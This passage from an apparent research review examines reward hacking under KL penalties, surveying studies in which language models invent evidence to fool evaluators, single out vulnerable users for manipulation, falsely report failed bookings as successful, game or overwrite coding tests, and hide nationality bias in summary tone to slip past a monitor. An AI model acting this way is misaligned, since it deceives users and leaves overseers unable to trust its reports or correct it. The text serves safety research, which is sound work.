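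The reward also gives a simple explanation for the programming result. Training selected programs that passed two easy tests, and evaluators relied on easy tests. The trained programs therefore exploited a weakness that the researchers had copied from real evaluators, including on new tests written by real people. This is moderate evidence that a model can learn to satisfy a weak check without doing the task, because only ten evaluators took part and the statistical evidence that they got worse at judging programs was borderline (p = 0.049).

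### How little the model had to change

Wen and colleagues don't report the weight of any KL penalty. They trained with the software library trlX, and according to trlX's *Configs* page, its version of PPO has a setting for the penalty's initial weight. Chandna and colleagues mention retuning the KL penalty when they switched models, which suggests that the original code had one. But they don't report a weight either, so the experiment can't show how well a penalty of any particular size works.

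It is possible to calculate how little divergence the effect required. Suppose an evaluator's verdict depends only on the output and on chance. Raising acceptance of wrong reading answers from 46.7% to 70.2% then requires a KL divergence of at least

0.702 · ln(0.702 / 0.467) + 0.298 · ln(0.298 / 0.533) ≈ 0.29 − 0.17 ≈ 0.11 nats.

For programs, the same calculation gives 0.07 nats. The real training runs probably moved the models much further, because they changed many things besides acceptance. But to rule out an effect of this size, a developer would need a limit so strict that the model could hardly improve at anything.

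The effect required little change to the models because they were already good at misleading people. Evaluators accepted between 41% and 47% of the original reading model's wrong answers. That model already invented evidence, so training only had to favor its more convincing inventions. The misleading outputs were human-like in content, since people also make up statistics, quote out of context and write programs that handle only the easy cases, but nobody measured how likely a person would be to write them.

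### Singling out users who are easy to fool

Raters paid to judge answers are trying to find mistakes, but a user who clicks a thumbs-up may only be reporting how a reply made them feel. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studies this kind of user approval. Carroll later took part in the reanalysis of Wen and colleagues' experiments.

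Williams and colleagues trained chatbots on feedback from users simulated by another language model. The users wanted emotional support, help with bookings, advice about risky actions, or answers to political questions. Some gave high ratings to harmful replies, and the chatbots reliably learned to exploit this. One encouraged a fictional recovering addict to take a small amount of methamphetamine to get through the work week. In the booking task, chatbots learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded.

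Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the chatbots learned to identify them from the conversation and manipulate them, while behaving appropriately with almost everyone else. A developer who read a random sample of conversations could easily miss this, and standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity mostly failed to detect it.

A KL penalty doesn't discourage such targeting. The best policy under the penalty adjusts the probabilities of replies separately for each conversation, based on the rewards in that conversation. If a reply earns a high reward from one user and a low reward from another, the policy makes it more likely with the first user and less likely with the second.

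Averaging over conversations can also hide the change. Suppose the starting model would encourage a vulnerable user's drug habit once in 10,000 conversations, and training makes it do so every time. The divergence is about 9.2 nats in each of those conversations. If conversations with vulnerable users make up 2% of the total and the model doesn't change in the rest, the average is only about 0.18 nats. A limit of 5 nats on the average would therefore allow this change, though the same limit on each conversation would prevent it.

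Williams and colleagues trained chatbots with Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), which learns from replies labeled good or bad. KTO compares the model's probability for each reply with that of a reference copy, and a weight controls how freely the two may differ, much as in DPO. This constraint kept the chatbots fluent but didn't stop the manipulation. The researchers also trained the chatbots over repeated rounds of new conversations. If developers replace the reference copy with the latest model after each round, small changes can add up to a large departure from the original model.

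The harmful replies were human-like in that a bad friend might write them, though a competent therapist almost never would. A constraint based on how careful therapists behave could therefore block replies that a constraint based on people in general would allow. The starting models in these experiments were finished chatbots that already avoided most harmful advice, so in this respect they were more cautious than many people. Training overcame that caution when the reward was high enough.

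Williams and colleagues tried two remedies separately: adding safety examples to the training data, and using other language models to filter out problematic conversations. Both helped in some settings but backfired in others, sometimes by producing subtler manipulation. A filter removes only the manipulation it recognizes, so training can still reward the rest.

The researchers designed some of the simulated users to reward manipulation, so the experiments can't show how many real users would do the same. They do show that a model can learn during training to find a small group of such users without anyone telling it to look for them.

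### Selecting the most persuasive reply

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) ran experiments in which 19 language models tried to change the views of almost 77,000 people on 707 political issues. They then checked the accuracy of more than 466,000 claims the models had made.

The most relevant method used a reward model that predicted how persuasive a reply would be. At each turn, the chatbot wrote several candidate replies, and the system sent the participant the one with the highest predicted persuasiveness (best-of-n sampling). Training for persuasion, which included this method, increased persuasiveness by as much as 51%, and changing the instructions increased it by as much as 27%. Tailoring messages to the individual had a smaller effect.

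The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. The most persuasive models made many factual claims, and more of those claims were false. When GPT-4o was instructed to persuade by giving as much information as possible, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%.

This doesn't prove that the false claims persuaded people. A model that has to produce many facts quickly may run out of good ones and start making mistakes, while its accurate claims do most of the persuading. The cause makes little difference to a participant who leaves with false beliefs, but it matters for the remedy. If false claims aren't what persuades people, developers could penalize them without losing much persuasiveness.

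Best-of-n kept each reply close to the underlying chatbot. With 12 candidates, for example, the divergence is at most about 1.6 nats per reply, but the total over seven turns could reach about 11 nats.

The individual messages resembled ordinary political argument, in which people also use doubtful facts. But few people could produce such a steady stream of specific claims on any of 707 issues within seconds. A constraint based on what people actually write in live conversations might therefore have made the models less persuasive, but one based on the chatbot's usual behavior wouldn't have, because chatbots can already produce claims at this rate.

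The participants in these experiments weren't overseers, and the system was used to change their political views rather than to earn their approval, so the results show only part of what approval training might do. But a reward model trained on human reactions selected replies that were more persuasive and less reliable, and the unmodified model had generated all of them.

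## Exploiting automated graders in coding and agent training

Much of the training that improves models at mathematics and code uses ordinary programs as graders. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model receives a reward when a program accepts its work, for example because the answer matches a stored one or the code passes a set of tests. The program checks only what its developers thought to check, so a model can score well without doing the task.

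The responses are also much longer than chatbot replies. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, lets a model write up to 20,480 tokens per problem. At that length, an average divergence of only 0.05 nats per token adds up to about 1,000 nats. A coding agent may edit files and run programs many times before the grader checks anything. People seldom write out their reasoning at such length, so it's hard to say what a human-like response would be.

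### Why developers loosened the KL penalty

DAPO's grader gives 1 point if the model's final answer matches the correct one and −1 otherwise. The developers avoided a learned reward model because the model being trained tends to exploit it. They also rewrote the problems so that every answer was a whole number, which a program can check reliably.

DAPO also removed the KL penalty. The paper argues that RLHF is meant to adjust a model's behavior without moving it far from its starting point, whereas a model learning to reason at length may have to move a long way. DAPO raised the score of Qwen2.5-32B, an open base model, from near zero to 50% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. But the paper's breakdown of the improvement doesn't isolate the effect of removing the penalty.

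Other developers made similar choices:

- *Magistral* (2025), which describes reasoning models from the French company Mistral, drops the penalty because the model diverges substantially anyway and keeping a second copy to measure the divergence costs too much computing power.
- *UloRL* (2025), a recipe for training on very long responses, follows DAPO in removing it.
- *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that different subjects benefit from different penalty strengths, and that a weak penalty or none can work better in mathematics.

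*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) says that RLVR in practice often uses little or no KL penalty. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) says it doesn't know whether the leading companies use one.

Dropping the penalty is reasonable when the grader checks whole-number answers, because a model can rarely produce the right number without solving the problem. It is riskier for code, where a program can pass every test and still be wrong.

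DAPO keeps another limit, called clipping, which discourages large changes in a token's probability during each round of training. But clipping measures change from the model at the start of that round, so the limit moves with the model. DAPO's upper limit is an increase of about 28% per round. At that rate, a token that starts with a probability of one in a thousand could become almost certain after 28 rounds.

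Even developers who keep the KL penalty may change its reference model during training. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) uses the penalty to keep training stable and responses varied, but periodically replaces the reference model with a recent copy of the model in training. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that training in k such stages has the same optimum as training once with a penalty k times weaker.

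Suppose a model games its tests in 1% of responses, and gaming earns 1 extra point. With a penalty weight of 0.5, the best policy games the tests 7% of the time after one stage and 97% after four. In the paper's experiments, however, resetting the reference produced better work than a single stage. The argument about the best policy can't explain that result.

A reset replaces the reference model, which imitated people, with one that has already learned to satisfy the grader. If the new model has started to game the tests, the penalty will help preserve that behavior.

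### Testing the penalty against a flawed grader

The most direct evidence comes from *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026). The three UK AISI researchers were reproducing an Anthropic study of models that learned to game the company's own training environments. They trained open models on programming problems whose grader had three deliberate flaws, each of which let a program pass without solving the problem.

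In one set of experiments, the researchers described the flaws to each model and told it not to exploit them. They trained four models, with 7 billion to 120 billion parameters, using KL penalty weights of 0, 0.005 and 0.02. All four learned to game the tests at most of these settings. The researchers also tried a weight of 0.1 on a 32-billion-parameter model called Olmo. Lower weights generally made gaming appear sooner and more consistently. In one Olmo run, the model learned to game the tests and later stopped.

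In follow-up experiments, UK AISI trained Olmo three times with the penalty and three times without it. Models again learned to game the tests in both conditions, but models trained with the penalty were less likely to mention the gaming in their written reasoning.

These weights were too small to offer much protection. With a weight of 0.02, 1 point of reward can offset 50 nats of divergence, and with a weight of 0.1 it can offset 10. These figures are rough because the algorithm rescales rewards during training. In the "Sydney" example, keeping a 1% mistake below 10% took a weight of about 0.42. A weight that high would also make it much harder for the model to learn anything new.

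The experiment therefore shows that a weak KL penalty doesn't reliably prevent test gaming. It says less about a strict human-likeness constraint, for three reasons:

- The reference models weren't close imitations of people. Two had learned to follow instructions from example conversations, and the other two were finished reasoning models from OpenAI.
- Describing the flaws made them easy to find. It may also have made the reference model more likely to exploit them, which would lower the KL penalty for doing so.
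- The researchers chose very hard problems, on which Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded only about 5% of the time. The models had little chance of earning the reward honestly, much like the reading models in Wen and colleagues' experiment.

The researchers also tested models that had to recall the flaws because the prompts didn't mention them. They first trained each model on about 70,000 synthetic documents, such as news articles and blog posts, that described the exploits. Before reinforcement learning, without a description in the prompt, these models gamed tests very rarely and the original models never did. During reinforcement learning, both Olmo models learned to game the tests in both of their runs, but neither OpenAI model did. These runs had no KL penalty, so they aren't evidence against human-likeness constraints, but they suggest that training a model on descriptions of an exploit can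 make it use the exploit often enough for reinforcement learning to amplify the behavior.

An exploit that works on many problems may also be easier to learn. *Wrong the Same Way* found that gaming increased when the same flaw worked across more prompts, though whether gaming rose or fell also depended on the size of the training steps. The effect disappeared when each prompt had its own copy of the model. In the UK AISI experiments, the same three exploits worked on every problem.

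A stronger KL penalty also failed to help when the grader was another language model. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on a judge's scores, with penalty weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. Evaluation by a stronger judge showed similar reward hacking at every weight. The four nonzero weights did constrain the model, though again fairly loosely.

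These failures are consistent with the theory. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) explains that a KL penalty limits how much a policy changes but not in which direction. Gaming is sure to stay rare only if the reference model rarely does it and the total divergence is small. If the reference model games one response in a thousand, half a nat of divergence can raise the rate to about 13%.

Models don't always learn to game a flawed grader. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes many failed attempts to produce this behavior with reinforcement learning, mainly in Qwen3 models with 8 or 14 billion parameters. The models' small size probably doesn't explain the failures, because *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* produced the behavior in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that could overwrite its tests. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an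 RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov (2026) trained two much larger models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B, on a varied set of flawed coding tasks. Both models reliably learned to game these tasks and also gamed tasks structured differently from those in training.

### Rewarding steps the overseer approves of

In *MONA* (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tried to prevent reward hacking that unfolds over several steps, even when the overseer can't recognize it.

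An agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning learns to choose the action a in situation s that maximizes

r(s, a) + expected later rewards.

An early action can therefore earn credit for making a later reward easier to obtain. An agent trained with MONA instead maximizes

r(s, a) + A(s, a),

where A is the overseer's estimate, made in advance, of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The training is short-sighted, but the approval looks ahead. This is close to Christiano's approval-directed agent, which also chooses each action by the overseer's judgment and not by its later results. MONA adds the immediate reward, r(s, a).

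In the paper's main coding experiment, a model first writes ten tests for a problem and then writes a program to pass them. A language model rates the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how thoroughly they cover the problem. The program's reward depends on the share of the model's own tests that the program passes, with a small penalty for length. The reward for writing good tests has a tenth of the weight of the reward for passing them.

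Suppose the model earns 0.10 points for writing thorough tests and another 0.60 for passing 60% of them, for a total of 0.70. Trivial tests earn 0.08, and passing them all earns another 1.00, for a total of 1.08. Ordinary training favors the trivial tests because it adds the two rewards. MONA trains the test-writing step only on the first reward (0.10 versus 0.08), so it favors the thorough tests.

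The actual training followed this pattern. Farquhar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.5 Flash ten times with each method, using the same rewards. They told the model to act as a bad programmer because it was otherwise too good at these problems to show much improvement. After about 500 steps of ordinary training, the model often wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, it used a list that was already in order, so a program that returned the list unchanged passed every test. The model trained with MONA earned a lower measured reward but wrote better programs, judged by separate tests it never saw.

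Farquhar and colleagues say parts of the training procedure are proprietary, so it is unclear whether a KL penalty was used. A constraint on whole responses might have caught this exploit, because few programmers would write the same test ten times.

Their loan experiment is a harder case for human-likeness. A model summarizes a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects the loan using only the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. The model gains 1 point for matching the rewarded decision and loses 1 point otherwise, so a model that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

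Under ordinary training, the model exceeded that limit, although a monitor found almost no references to nationality. The model had learned to describe English applicants more doubtfully than Welsh ones with the same finances, and to base its decision on the tone. Under MONA, it scored about 0.4, and changing the applicant's nationality made little difference. A human loan officer could have written any of these summaries, so a rule against unhumanlike text would probably have missed the nationality encoded in their tone.

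### What MONA's restriction costs

MONA limits an agent to plans whose steps look good to the overseer. That differs from limiting it to things people would do, because people can often recognize a good idea they wouldn't have had themselves. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval equals the reward an expert would earn after taking over from the agent, a perfectly trained MONA agent does at least as well as the expert. A perfect imitator could only match the expert.

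MONA also doesn't depend on a well-behaved starting model. In a simple grid game, an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole, but it could score with two if it first used a box to block a camera. One agent started with a policy that always did this, and MONA trained it to stop. A KL penalty toward the same starting policy would have discouraged that improvement.

MONA's main drawback is that the agent may miss good plans that the overseer can't appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game of the 2016 match between AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and the champion Lee Sedol. Experts at first thought the move was a blunder, so an overseer probably wouldn't have approved it. In *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, an AXRP interview with one of MONA's developers, Filan is less sure, because Lee and the commentators took the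 move seriously once they saw it. Lindner agreed that a team of experts might have approved it after discussion. The developers don't recommend MONA for current systems because they think people can still detect and correct reward hacking in them.

Good approval is also hard to build. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) returned to the grid game and compared an ideal overseer with one that learned from examples. The figures for ordinary training and ideal approval come from the original project's published data.

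| Training | Blocked the camera to score twice | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned overseer | 0.0% | 11.9% |

This game had no human-likeness constraint. The last row is weak evidence about safety, because that agent seldom did anything useful. It trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, so more training might help. Heath's learned overseer subtracted the predicted chance of cheating from the predicted chance of good behavior. It therefore needed examples of cheating, which people wouldn't have if they couldn't recognize cheating.

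The problem can return when an overseer relies on actual results. In another version of the loan experiment, the researchers based approval on the decision a separate, fixed model made after reading the summary. The model in training learned to influence that decision through the summary's tone, and nationality affected the outcome again.

Filan also objected that if the grader in the coding experiment had rated trivial and thorough tests equally, MONA training would not have favored the thorough ones. Lindner replied that the language model grading the tests probably rated thorough ones somewhat higher, as a human would, even though its instructions mentioned only correctness. The team hadn't tried a grader that measured correctness alone. MONA removes the incentive to prepare for later cheating, but the overseer still has to rate honest work at least slightly higher.

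MONA doesn't prevent reward hacking within a single step. In the coding experiment, a model could still write a program that recognized each test and returned the expected answer, though a separate penalty for long programs discouraged this. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the agent still has an incentive to make a human rater think an action will turn out well when it won't. They name sycophancy as a problem MONA can't solve, because one flattering reply can earn a high rating immediately.
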